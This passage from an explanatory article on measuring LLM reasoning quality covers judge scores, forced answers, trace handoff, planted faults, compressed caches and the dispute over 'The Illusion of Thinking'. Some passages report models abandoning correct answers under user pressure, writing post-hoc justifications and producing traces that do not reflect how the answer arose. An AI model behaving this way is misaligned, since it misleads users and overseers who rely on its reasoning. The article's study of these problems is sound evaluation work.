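Some failures come from errors in the test. Beesetty traced many of the disagreements between the judge and the native speakers to one pair of problems whose Bengali and Chinese translations omitted a necessary clause. The models were therefore solving a different problem from the one in the answer key, and the judge treated the mismatch as faulty reasoning. Problems where both models have sound traces but "wrong" answers are the first place to look for such errors.

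### Why one average hides the diagnosis

Combining the signals into one score for reasoning quality can hide the difference between broken reasoning and lost answers. If we multiply similarity by 100 and average it with the three percentages in the first table, P gets 68.8 and R gets 69.5, although P reasons well but can't deliver its answers, while R gives answers that its reasoning doesn't support. P may need only a better extractor or a little training on the answer format, neither of which would improve R's reasoning. Changing the weights would separate these two models but could make another pair look alike. Counting how many signals fell is no better, because R has only one large change.

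*Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) provides a real example. Its framework, RQEval, gives models six scores and combines them into several weighted averages. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the equally weighted average was 0.683 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.682 for Phi-2, a much smaller model. But DeepSeek-V3 answered 62.4% of the questions correctly, while Phi-2 answered 52.4% correctly, about what guessing would achieve. Phi-2 made up the difference with higher scores for using few tokens and for avoiding contradictions between neighbouring sentences.

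Averaging over different kinds of behaviour or problem can also hide a change in one of them. In Kaplan's study of drift, fine-tuning on harmful advice made models more self-interested, but their overall score across seven traits did not change in an early test. In the study of faster models, one version that skipped layers lost 0.7 points on English prose but 2.5 on multi-step mathematics.

### Studies that ran several measures side by side

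In RQEval, the broadest of these studies, Şenol and colleagues tested seven models on 975 problems from four benchmarks. Four of their scores depend on the final answer: accuracy, agreement between repeated answers, stability when the question is reworded, and accuracy relative to length. Across the 28 combinations of model and benchmark, the correlations between these scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.93. The score for avoiding contradictions had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.083).

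This fits the idea that answers and traces need to be measured separately, but the evidence is weak. The interval for that correlation runs from −0.44 to +0.29, and a score that measured nothing useful would also be unrelated to accuracy. Any one-sentence response gets full marks on the contradiction score, and Phi-2, the least accurate model, scored highest on it. Most models were also limited to 256 tokens, which may have cut off some solutions.

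The study's original extraction program could find the answer "5" inside "25" and "D" inside "drastic", and it counted two answers as different if their wording differed. Correcting both faults made the answer-based scores much more strongly related and removed most of the differences between rankings under different weights. Strict exact match and recovered accuracy are computed in mostly the same way, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

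Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared perplexity and embedding similarity with a judge's ratings in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. They pushed models to write about a chosen concept, such as carrots, using prompts, fine-tuning or changes to the models' internal activations. They averaged each measure over 1,000 texts for each of 48 combinations of model and method.

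| Automatic measure | Judge's rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the text and the concept's name | Presence of the concept | 0.97 |
| Perplexity under an unaltered model | Fluency | 0 |
| Number of different words divided by all words | Fluency | 0.81 |

Similarity tracked the topic almost perfectly, which supports using it to detect drift. Perplexity failed because repetitive text and fluent text both scored low, while some fluent but unusual writing scored high. One model repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". That sentence has six different words out of ten, and ten copies of it have six out of a hundred, so the ratio of different words to total words, in the last row, shows the repetition. The ratio also falls as ordinary text gets longer, so comparisons need passages of equal length.

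People rated 1,200 of the texts on the same scale as the judge, with a kappa of 0.779 for the concept and 0.620 for fluency, so the judge is a reasonable standard here. But the texts were short and contained no mathematical reasoning, and correlations between averages don't show how well a measure works on a single response. An unaltered model also computed the perplexity figures from the altered model's text, so they are weak evidence about perplexity on reference solutions. *TRACE* (2026) found a similar weakness when GPT-4.1 chose between two reasoning models' responses to mathematics problems. Perplexity predicted the choice 50.57% of the time, which is about chance.

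The judge scores in XDomainBench support a narrower conclusion, that differences in wording do not explain the decline in scores as questions combine more scientific fields. Gong and colleagues scored answers by the share of the reference answer's words they contained, and also had LLM judges decide whether the answers were correct. As questions went from one field to four, the word score fell from 31.3 to 21.9 and the judges' score fell from 37.1 to 26.8, so the gap between them barely changed, from 5.8 points to 4.9.

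Gong and colleagues describe the result as reasoning collapse, but the models were told to give only the final answer. The judge therefore had no reasoning to assess and only checked the answers, though leniently. In the table of models P to S, the two scores would fill the columns for strict exact match and recovered accuracy, and the other three columns would be empty.

No published study appears to have validated the four signals together as a diagnostic for reasoning, so the case for the procedure rests on separate evidence for each signal. A direct test would need models with known damage of each kind, and people to label their traces without seeing the scores.

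## Tests that confirm the diagnosis

The four signals describe what a model wrote, and one pattern can have several causes. For example, an overly lenient answer extractor widens the gap that usually indicates answer failure. Interventions give stronger evidence because the evaluator changes one part of the process and checks whether the right answer appears. The three interventions in the table work best on problems that the baseline solved and the altered model failed.

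| Test | Result under answer failure | Result under reasoning collapse | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the trace and force an answer | The right answer | No better than with an empty trace | The model can answer without the trace |
| Give the trace to another model | The reader reaches the right answer | The reader does no better than with the problem alone | The reader solves the problem itself |
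| Give the altered model a sound trace | The right result, still badly delivered | Success only when little reasoning is left to do | The model copies the last number |

### Forcing an answer

Forcing an answer means cutting the altered model's trace at a chosen point, adding the closing tag and "Answer:", and letting the model write only the next few tokens. After response B's trace, which ends in "48 − 19 = 29", a model that can use its own reasoning should write 29. For a looping response, the best place to cut is just before the loop starts, because the repeated text may disturb the answer.

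The model should also answer with an empty trace, because the pencil problem is easy enough that a model looping as in response C might still write 29 without any working. Only an improvement over the empty trace is evidence about the reasoning.

In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces into tenths and forced an answer after each one. They tested three Qwen3 and two gpt-oss models on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. They took the answer letter with the highest next-token probability as the forced answer. Accuracy rose from 31–42% without a trace to 49–73% with the full trace on GPQA Diamond, and from 40–50% to 61–79% on MMLU-Pro.

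They then replaced each full trace with other text of the same length. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with no trace, in percentage points, as a range across the five models.

| Text before the forced answer | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own trace | +18.2 to +30.8 | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens, shuffled | +0.3 to +9.3 | +4.7 to +10.8 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 | −1.6 to +0.7 |
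| A trace for another question | −5.7 to +3.0 | −18.4 to −6.2 |

Most of the gain therefore came from coherent reasoning about the question. But shuffled tokens, which contain no line of reasoning, also helped, so a forced answer can be right just because the trace contains the right words. Repeating the test with a shuffled copy of the altered model's trace measures this effect.

The test itself can also create answer failures. Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped between the 90% and 100% points of the trace. In about 27% of cases, the model began a LaTeX box where the test expected a letter, and the most probable letter was then usually A. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 33.6% in these cases and 71.6% in the others. Recording the probability outside the permitted answers exposes the problem, and letting the model write several tokens should avoid it.

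Some models barely use their traces. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) compared how probable a model's final answer was after shortened traces and after the full trace. A score near zero on this comparison means shortening the trace hardly changes the answer. After reinforcement learning, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored below 0.1 on 18 of 40 tasks. On such tasks, a correct forced answer is not evidence that the trace was sound.

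### Models that give in under pressure

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, used forced answers to study cases in which the trace reaches the right answer but the model reports a wrong one. They asked the model a question, then challenged it eight times without new evidence, using messages such as "Are you sure?" or a suggested wrong answer. They used 700 questions each from a general-knowledge set, MMLU-Pro and GSM8K. A judge read only the trace and named the answer it reached.

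The main figure is how often the model's trace still reached the correct answer in the first round where a correct answer turned wrong. For Qwen3-32B with thinking mode on, this was 50.7% on general knowledge and 50.0% on MMLU-Pro. With thinking off, it was 12.8% and 14.6%. On GSM8K with thinking on, it was 32%, from only 25 cases. Li and colleagues suggest that the GSM8K rate is lower because the answer is itself the last step of the arithmetic.

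They conclude that reasoning in a separate section creates the mismatch. These percentages exaggerate the effect, because the model also flipped its answers less often with thinking on. On general knowledge, 12.0% of answers flipped with thinking and 30.1% without. Multiplying these rates by the shares above shows that the answer changed while the trace stayed right on about 6% of all questions with thinking and 4% without. The difference was larger for flips where the trace also failed to reach the right answer, which occurred on about 6% of questions with thinking and 26% without.

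To find where the fault arises, Li and colleagues examined the next-token probabilities immediately after the trace. In 84% of 80 cases with a correct trace and a wrong answer, the correct letter was the most probable, and its average probability was 0.82. They infer that something later in generation overrides the correct answer. Chance may explain part of this. If the model sampled its answers, it would choose something other than a letter with a probability of 0.82 about one time in five, and the study selected cases where the answer was wrong. Generating the answer several times from the same trace would test this.

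A check by GPT-4o mostly supported the judge's labels. GPT-4o read 100 of the traces labelled as right and named the same answer in 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and disagreed on one.

An answer failure of this kind can be hard to repair. When the model rewrote its answers to match its traces, 13% of the rewrites on general knowledge corrected an answer and 56% made one worse. The traces also contained the wrong option the user had suggested, and the model often adopted it in the rewritten answer.

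### Handing the trace to another model

A second model can show whether a trace contains enough to reach the answer. The evaluator removes the final answer from the altered model's trace, gives the second model the problem and the trace, and compares its answer with the known one. The second model also has to attempt each problem without the trace. Only the problems it fails alone are useful, because success on the others doesn't show that the trace contained enough.

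If the reader fails 100 problems alone but solves 70 of them with the baseline's traces, then 70 is the standard for judging the altered model's traces. If the reader solves 65 with those traces, most of the reasoning is intact, but if it solves only 10, the reasoning has probably broken down.

The model reading the trace should answer immediately, because a capable reader can repair a faulty trace. Ballon and colleagues gave readers partial traces that had led another model to a wrong answer. On GPQA Diamond, with 80% of the trace, readers that had to answer at once were right 16.4–24.6% of the time, depending on the pair of models, while readers that could keep reasoning were right 25.5–50.3% of the time. Answering at once also has a drawback, since those readers repeated the first model's wrong answer 50.2–66.1% of the time.

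A reader may also just copy a result from the trace. On AIME competition problems, *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) found that readers forced to answer usually succeeded only once the partial trace contained the final answer, while readers that could continue the trace often succeeded earlier. Deleting every statement of the result makes the test stricter, but a trace that ends in "48 − 19 =" still leaves the reader only a subtraction to do.

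Yu and colleagues developed this kind of test into a measure called Sufficiency of Reasoning. They delete the model's answer wherever it appears in the trace and give the remaining text to GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. A trace scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they differ. After reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. A Llama model's trace for one puzzle shrank to "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 mini gave almost the same results, with a correlation of 0.97.

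This score doesn't depend on the known answer. Response E would score 1 if the reader arrived at 27 both times, so a wrong trace can be "sufficient". Yu and colleagues also call the measure permissive, because a trace can score 1 with steps missing. A low score is more informative, because it means the trace is too vague to follow without the question. Traces that merely restate the question could also score well, so a stricter version removes the restatement first.

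### Giving the altered model a sound trace

Replacing the altered model's trace with a sound one from the baseline tests whether the altered model can finish it. The model gets half the trace, then 80%, then everything except the final answer, and continues normally each time.

A model with answer failure should reach the right result wherever the trace is cut, but still omit the marker or write the number in words. A collapsed model should do well when only the answer line is missing, and worse when it has to do more of the reasoning itself. If a model fails even with the complete trace, it may be unable to copy a result from the trace to the answer line, and the test cannot show whether it could have done the reasoning.

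A model that succeeds with the complete trace may only have copied the last number. Giving it a trace from a different problem tests this, because a model that copies will report the other problem's answer. The baseline should finish the same shortened traces, to show how many failures occur without the alteration. The test may still overstate the altered model's ability, because the model starts from correct text. Perplexity on a reference solution can do so for the same reason.

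### Planting known failures

Besides serving as controls, edited baseline responses can test the whole scoring procedure. Evaluators take perhaps 100 baseline responses with sound reasoning and correct answers, edit a separate copy of each to introduce each kind of damage, and score all the copies. The copies don't need labeling because evaluators already know how each one was damaged. The table lists the results to expect based on the evidence for each signal. Evaluators would then replace these with measured rates.

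| Planted failure | Strict exact match | Recovered accuracy | Judge score | Similarity | Perplexity under an unaltered scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer marker removed | Falls | Holds | Holds | Holds | Rises slightly at the end |
| Last quarter and answer cut off | Falls | Usually falls | Should fall | Falls slightly | Changes little |
| Steps shuffled, answer kept | Holds | Holds | Should fall | Falls slightly | Rises |
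| One number altered, answer kept | Holds | Holds | Should fall | Holds | Rises at that number |
| Answer replaced by a loop | Falls | Falls unless the result came earlier | Should fall | Falls if the embedding model reads that far | Falls |

Checking perplexity on reference solutions requires a model with known damage instead, such as Kaplan's versions that skip layers.

The judge column is the least certain. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) audited a metric that counts a solution only if its answer is right and a judge approves the reasoning. They took 720 correctly answered solutions to mathematics problems and made four damaged copies of each. One copy had a number in the middle changed slightly. Another lost the last quarter of its trace but kept its final answer. The table gives the percentage that each judge accepted.

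| Version | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One number altered | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Last quarter of the trace removed | 85 | 92 | 87 |
| Wrong final answer, trace unchanged | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| The same wrong answer throughout | 25 | 54 | 62 |

Altering the number had no measurable effect on any judge. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 rejected most solutions with a wrong final answer, but they accepted more of them when the wrong value also ran through the trace, even though that damages the reasoning more. They seem to have mainly checked whether the trace agreed with the answer. R1-distill, the metric's specified judge, accepted most of the wrong answers.

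The audit may make judges look worse than they are. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether each altered number affected later steps, so some edits may just be typos in sound work. *C2-Faith* (2026) replaced a whole step with a plausible but illogical one, and judge accuracy was between 81% and 100%, depending on the kind of edit. A judge may therefore catch a broken step but miss a wrong digit, so the calibration table needs a separate row for each type of error.

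Judges can also compare a response with its damaged copy. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) found that a small Qwen judge preferred the undamaged English response 81.5% of the time. But its verdict changed in 37% of pairs when the two responses swapped places. The test used only ten original responses per language.

Planted faults need checking too, since an edit can accidentally leave a step valid. In *FaithformBench* (2026), a language model rewrote 12,784 reasoning steps to make them invalid, and three judges found on average that 97.8% of the rewrites had worked. *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (2026) suggests other faults to plant, such as unsupported conclusions, missing details and fluent digressions. It combines up to six faults in a trace, but planting one at a time shows which fault a signal detected.

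A judge's detection rate for planted faults should not go into the correction formula for real faults, because an altered model's own mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than planted ones.

### Traces that a program can check

In some tasks, a program can check every step the model writes, which gives ground-truth labels for naturally occurring mistakes. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) builds such a task, ChainSearch, from the numbers game Countdown. The model gets six numbers and must combine some of them to reach a target. With 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, one solution is 10 × 50 = 500, then 500 − 75 = 425. The model's trace lists the available numbers after each step, marks every return to an earlier position, and ends with the complete expression.

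A program can check whether each calculation is legal, whether the list of numbers is right, and whether the target can still be reached. For example, 6 × 75 = 450 is correct arithmetic, but a model that starts with it can't reach the target of 425 without going back. Nwadike and colleagues trained a model with 3 million parameters on the task in two stages and measured how often its output passed each check.

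| Check | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The final expression is readable | 95.63% | 99.33% |
| The calculation is legal | 93.58% | 96.37% |
| The new list of numbers is right | 92.93% | 95.16% |
| The final expression equals the target | 25.20% | 71.12% |

After fine-tuning, 28.9% of answers were wrong but fewer than 1% were unreadable, so answer format explains almost none of the failures. The pretrained model solved only a quarter of the problems, although more than 90% of its steps were valid. A judge that checks steps one at a time could therefore approve most of a trace that never gets near the target. Small error rates also add up over a long trace. If 95.16% of the lists are right and errors are independent, only about 61% of ten-step traces will have every list right.

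With labels like these, an evaluator can measure how often a judge flags traces that contain an illegal step, and whether those traces have lower similarity scores. The rubric has to state that an abandoned attempt is a normal part of the search. The mismatched references used to set the similarity floor should come from problems with different targets, because problems with the same target can have almost identical traces. For example, the traces for 1, 2, 6, 8, 25 and 50 and for 2, 3, 6, 8, 25 and 50 both reach 202 as 2 + 8 × 25, after the same three false starts.

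ChainSearch traces use a rigid notation with no ordinary prose, so a judge's error rates on them may not hold for written solutions, where fluent text can mislead the judge.

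## Cases in which reasoning and answers came apart

Fine-tuning can stop a model from writing out its reasoning while its accuracy rises, and quantization can change the faults in its reasoning while accuracy barely moves. Other experiments found a larger mismatch between reasoning and answers. In some, the model still answered correctly after its reasoning had broken down, and in others a score of zero was little evidence of how well the model had reasoned.

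### Correct answers from a compressed cache

The most detailed evidence of answers outlasting reasoning comes from *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, an August 2026 study of compressed key-value caches. Compression normally affects both what a model writes and how much of its earlier text it can still use. To isolate the second effect, the researchers used a method called fixed-trace replay:

1. The uncompressed model solves a problem and writes a full trace.
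2. The model reads the problem and the trace again, and a compression method shrinks the part of the cache that holds the trace.
3. The model continues from the end of the trace and writes out its answer.

Every method starts from the same text, so any differences come from how much of it the model can still use. A judge labelled each answer as right or wrong and the reasoning as fully correct or not. Since the trace never changes, the reasoning label in effect applies to the solution that the model writes after it. A human auditor independently labelled 400 outputs and agreed with the judge on 94.6% of them (kappa 0.89).

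Ten of the eleven methods delete tokens from the cache. The researchers let these keep only 256 tokens per trace, about 2% of a typical trace on AIME problems. The eleventh, KIVI, keeps every token but stores it at 2-bit precision. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B with the full cache, KIVI, SnapKV and LagKV. SnapKV keeps the tokens that receive the most attention, and LagKV removes tokens that look redundant. Figures are percentages of all problems, and the last column is all right answers minus those with faulty reasoning.

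| Test | Cache | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | Full | 67.4 | 64.4 |
| | KIVI | 67.4 | 64.4 |
| | SnapKV | 50.0 | 17.0 |
| | LagKV | 36.3 | 18.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Full | 57.7 | 33.3 |
| | KIVI | 58.8 | 26.0 |
| | SnapKV | 56.7 | 13.1 |
| | LagKV | 57.9 | 5.7 |
| MedCalc (clinical calculation) | Full | 43.8 | 41.4 |
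| | KIVI | 44.0 | 40.2 |
| | SnapKV | 40.0 | 35.1 |
| | LagKV | 41.5 | 36.1 |
| RULER (retrieval from long texts) | Full | 78.9 | 68.4 |
| | KIVI | 64.3 | 53–56 |
| | SnapKV | 59.5 | 42.4 |
| | LagKV | 31.1 | 13.5 |

KIVI has a range on RULER because the paper's two figures for its faulty reasoning don't quite agree.

On AIME, SnapKV lowered accuracy by 17 points and the share of right answers with sound reasoning by 47 points. On GPQA Diamond, LagKV matched the full cache on accuracy, but only one in ten of its right answers had sound reasoning. This test is multiple-choice, so a model can pick the right option without a valid argument. Even with the full cache, 42% of right answers had faulty reasoning.

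In a separate comparison, the researchers included only AIME problems where both versions gave the same right answer and the full-cache reasoning was sound. The reasoning was faulty in 64.8% of these cases with SnapKV and 4.2% with KIVI. In 94% of the SnapKV cases with faulty reasoning, the model built a justification around an answer it already had. A likely explanation is that the model can recover the answer from a few tokens near the end of the trace, while the derivation is spread over thousands.

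These results would change which method an engineer picks. Across the ten deletion methods, accuracy on AIME ranged from 15.2% to 50.0%, but the share of right answers with sound reasoning ranged only from 12.6% to 23.3%. So most of the extra right answers from the more accurate methods came with unreliable reasoning.

Accuracy was much more informative on RULER, whose questions are about facts scattered through 32,000 tokens of text. A model that has lost the relevant facts has few other ways to find the answer, and the deletion methods cut accuracy from 78.9% to between 27.7% and 61.2%. Even KIVI, which the paper describes as close to the full cache on all measures, lost about 15 points of accuracy.

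On MedCalc, SnapKV left most of the reasoning sound but made the model easier to mislead. When the researchers inserted a wrong answer into the trace, the model kept its original answer 96.2% of the time with the full cache and 64.9% of the time with SnapKV.

The two other models showed a similar pattern on the 30 AIME problems from 2026. With the full cache, none of the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B's right answers had faulty reasoning. Under three of four deletion methods, 57% to 79% did. For a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the share rose from 42% with the full cache to between 67% and 73% under the same three methods.

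The gap between reasoning and answers was much smaller when the compressed model had to write its own trace. With a larger cache of 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 2026 AIME problems fell from 56.7% to at most 26.7%. Under two of the four methods, all the remaining right answers had sound reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, SnapKV lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 46.0%, while the share of right answers with faulty reasoning rose only from 23.7% to 25.3%. This setting is the closest to ordinary use, and most of the damage in it showed up as lower accuracy. Replay makes a large gap more likely because the text the model has just read usually contains the answer.

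The uncompressed model's results also differed between the two GPQA Diamond experiments. Faulty reasoning accompanied 42.3% of its right answers in the first and 23.7% in the second, though its accuracy was almost identical. Small differences in these judge-based figures therefore mean little.

### Training, inserted tokens and other languages

Reasoning and answers can also diverge during training. In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) trained models on programming, mathematics and common-sense questions, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. As training went on, accuracy rose but the share of traces with correct reasoning fell. The traces grew longer at first, then shorter.

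The drop in correct traces may reflect skipped steps rather than worse reasoning. Singh and colleagues counted a trace as correct only if it contained no false statements and skipped no steps, so a model that learned to leave out obvious steps would score lower. The trained models also kept their accuracy with reasoning switched off, which suggests that they no longer needed to write every step. Labeling missing steps and invalid steps separately would show which kind of fault increased.

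Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, tried to break a model's reasoning without changing its answer. They inserted random tokens into a question, equal to a fifth of its length, and used the model's gradients to replace some of them with more disruptive ones. In one example, they added the text "amps-bal" to a question about three children's balloons. The model still answered 16, but in its reasoning it treated "Amps-bal" as a fourth child and reached 18.

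Among questions the models had originally answered correctly, the attack produced a right answer with wrong reasoning in 3.7% to 13.7% of cases, depending on the model (five models, each averaged over three datasets). For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, the rate was 14.7%, but random insertions alone gave a rate of 10.0%. In another 46% of cases, the attack made the answer wrong, so the answers were not especially robust either.

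The models in this experiment also stated their answers before their reasoning, so the reasoning could not have produced the answers. The result mainly concerns explanations written afterwards and is weak evidence about models that write their reasoning first.

In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) looked for mismatches between reasoning and answers in different languages. Six models answered general-knowledge questions in English, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Ukrainian and Korean, producing about 65,000 reasoning traces. The researchers translated the traces into English, removed the final answers, and had a Llama judge name the option each trace supported. The judge chose a different option from the model's answer, or found no clear conclusion, in 0.9% to 3.1% of English cases and 8.5% to 13.3% of Korean cases.

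Mismatches were more common when the answer was wrong, but wrong answers don't account for the whole difference between languages. For Qwen2.5-32B, the published rates imply that about 9% of right answers in Korean lacked a supporting trace, compared with 1.5% in English.

The judge is the weak point of this study. On the 24 traces where two human annotators agreed with each other, the judge matched their answer on only 62.5%. Its 37.5% error rate is several times the mismatch rates it was measuring. In one of the paper's own examples, the judge reports A for a trace that explicitly rules out A and supports D. Translation errors could also make Korean reasoning look worse, and the translation check described in the paper covered 30 Spanish responses. The higher Korean mismatch rate may be real, but its size is uncertain.

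### Answers that fell further than the reasoning

In *MLLM-CTBench*, Guo, Hou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models that handle text and images on seven tasks in a row, then measured how much of each earlier task the models had forgotten. Judge scores for reasoning quality often stayed closer to their original level than answer accuracy did.

This pattern fits answer failure, but the scoring may also contribute. One new error can make a right answer wrong and reduce its accuracy score to zero, while the judge, scoring from 0 to 100, can still give partial credit for the rest of the trace. Guo and colleagues also found that the loss in accuracy most closely followed a loss of subject knowledge, so format problems are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

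Answer failure is a more likely explanation for one result in *When Reasoning Collapses* (2026). Ikramullah, Majeed and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether statements followed from a set of facts and rules. On problems that needed four steps of inference, it scored 90% when it answered directly and 0% when the prompt allowed it to reason first. They interpret this as a collapse of reasoning and describe some genuine errors, such as mishandled negations.

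But guessing between two or three labels should score well above zero. The evaluation reduced each response to one label, and if that step failed on longer responses, every answer would have counted as wrong. Two other models scored 0% on this test under both kinds of prompt, which also suggests a scoring fault. The test had only about 20 problems at each depth, so someone could have checked for this by reading all the responses in an hour.

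### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument about apparent collapse began in June 2025, when Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
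- In checker jumping, red and blue checkers on a line have to swap sides.
- In river crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there.
- In blocks world, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

A simulator checked every move. As the puzzles grew, accuracy fell to zero. The models wrote longer traces up to about that point and then shorter ones, although they had tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made almost no difference. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general reasoning abilities.

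Lawsen replied within days that the evaluation had mistaken practical limits for failures of reasoning. Besides the unsolvable river crossings, the main issue was the length of the solutions. The Tower of Hanoi with *N* disks takes at least 2^*N* − 1 moves, and each move takes about ten tokens to write. A solution for twelve disks needs about 41,000 tokens, but one for thirteen needs about 82,000, which exceeds the 64,000-token limit for Claude and DeepSeek-R1. In an independent replication, a model wrote out part of a solution and added that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

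Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows that the models could produce the correct method, but such programs are standard exercises, and writing one doesn't test whether a model can carry out hundreds of moves without a mistake.

Lawsen concedes in the reply that most models failed before nine disks, when the solution was still well short of the length limit, and suggests that they stopped early because they misjudged how much they could write. The Apple researchers' revised paper gives evidence against this. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, so the models were making mistakes long before length became a problem.

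The revised paper drops Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks and river crossings with six or more pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a re-test from July 2025, states that a crossing is solvable if and only if the boat holds at least four people or there are at most 2*k* − 1 pairs, where *k* is the boat's capacity. A three-person boat can therefore get up to five pairs across. But the models had already begun to fail with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in only 11 moves.

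| Puzzle | Shortest solution | Why models scored zero or close to it |
|---|---|---|
| River crossing, 3 pairs | 11 moves | They broke a rule early; Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed about four valid moves |
| Tower of Hanoi, 8 disks | 255 moves | They made a wrong move, typically around the 40th |
| Tower of Hanoi, 13 disks | 8,191 moves | The full list did not fit in 64,000 tokens |
| River crossing, 6 pairs, boat for 3 | None | No correct answer exists |

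Only the last two rows support Lawsen's explanation. Even the second row may not show a loss of reasoning. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time and errors are independent, it will complete 255 moves without a mistake only 8% of the time. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses a similar model of compounding errors to explain why some puzzles are harder to learn than others, based on the length of the solution, the number of possible moves and how locally each move acts.

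Compounding errors can't explain the result in the first row, because a model with the same error rate would complete an 11-move crossing 90% of the time. The Apple researchers suspect that the models had seen few examples of river crossings during training.

The researchers also looked for correct solutions in Claude's traces by extracting every candidate solution and running it through the simulator. For Tower of Hanoi puzzles with eight or more disks, almost none were correct. This check resembles a measurement of recovered accuracy, and a value near zero is strong evidence against answer failure. The search could still miss cases where the model had the right method but never wrote out a full list of moves.

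These results describe models from early 2025 and are not evidence about the limits of current ones. The curve that fell to zero combined impossible problems, solutions that were too long and genuine mistakes, so it could not show on its own why the models failed.

### Whether the trace is the right thing to measure

A more basic objection is that the quality of a trace may not matter. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested this by fine-tuning small models to answer questions about short texts. Every training example had the right answer, but one group of models learned from correct traces and another from incorrect ones. Each trace contained the question type and a quotation of the relevant fact, so a program could check both.

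On questions about events that overlap in time, Qwen3-1.7B reached 63.9% accuracy when trained on incorrect traces, 52.9% when trained on correct ones and 60.3% when trained without traces. Correct traces worked better on a set of web search questions and for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Still, training on incorrect traces did much less harm than one would expect if the models relied on the content of the traces.

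The paper's most quoted result is that correct traces led to correct solutions for only 28% of test problems. This figure seems to be a share of all problems, not just those with correct traces. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 79.4% of traces contained the right fact, and 51.8% of responses combined a correct trace with a wrong answer. About 28% of responses therefore had both a correct trace and a correct answer, which means the model answered correctly after roughly 35% of its correct traces.

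Even 35% is low, but some of the remaining cases may be answer failures. In these questions, the quoted fact usually contains the answer, so a model that quotes it and then answers wrongly has lost the answer at the last step. Strict scoring also contributed, as the same model had an accuracy of 39.6% but scored 56.8% on a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping answers.

Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether correct traces and correct answers were statistically independent in models trained on incorrect traces. They found no significant relationship and concluded that the two are independent. That conclusion is too strong, because a test can miss a weak relationship, and for one of the two models the test statistic was 2.93, fairly close to the usual significance threshold of 3.84.

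The objection doesn't depend on these figures, because a written trace need not be the computation that produced the answer. The models that Jiang and colleagues tested had committed to an answer before they wrote any reasoning, and Yu and colleagues found tasks where shortening the trace hardly changed the answer. Bhambri and colleagues cite work from their group in which swapping the traces in the training data for maze-solving models did little harm to accuracy. If a trace helps mainly by giving the model more tokens in which to compute, its wording could be wrong without affecting the answer.

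But other evidence suggests that the content of a trace often matters. In Ballon and colleagues' experiments, models gained far more from their own traces than from traces for other questions. How much a model depends on its trace therefore varies with the model and the task, and has to be tested in each case.

Invalid steps matter whether or not the model used them to reach its answer, mainly because people read traces and act on them. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* makes this argument for clinical calculations, where a doctor may accept a result only after checking the steps. If the steps are invalid, the doctor may reject a correct figure or trust a wrong one. Invalid steps can also mislead a student learning from a worked solution.

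The traces that help a model most can be hard for people to follow. Bhambri and colleagues found that training on DeepSeek-R1's long traces gave the highest accuracy in all but one of their models. But in a study of 100 participants, with 25 rating each of four kinds of trace, the R1 traces were rated the hardest to follow. Short traces generated by a program were among the easiest, but the models trained on them were the least accurate.

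Those who make this reply concede that a sound trace is not evidence of how the model reached its answer. They also concede that worse traces may do no harm if the answers stay correct and nobody reads the traces, as when software uses only the final number.

A judge's finding that every step in a trace is valid does not establish that the steps reflect what led the model to its output. This limitation matters more for oversight than for checking results. A doctor checking a dose needs valid steps, but someone reading traces to find out why an AI system took an action needs the steps to reflect what actually led to it.
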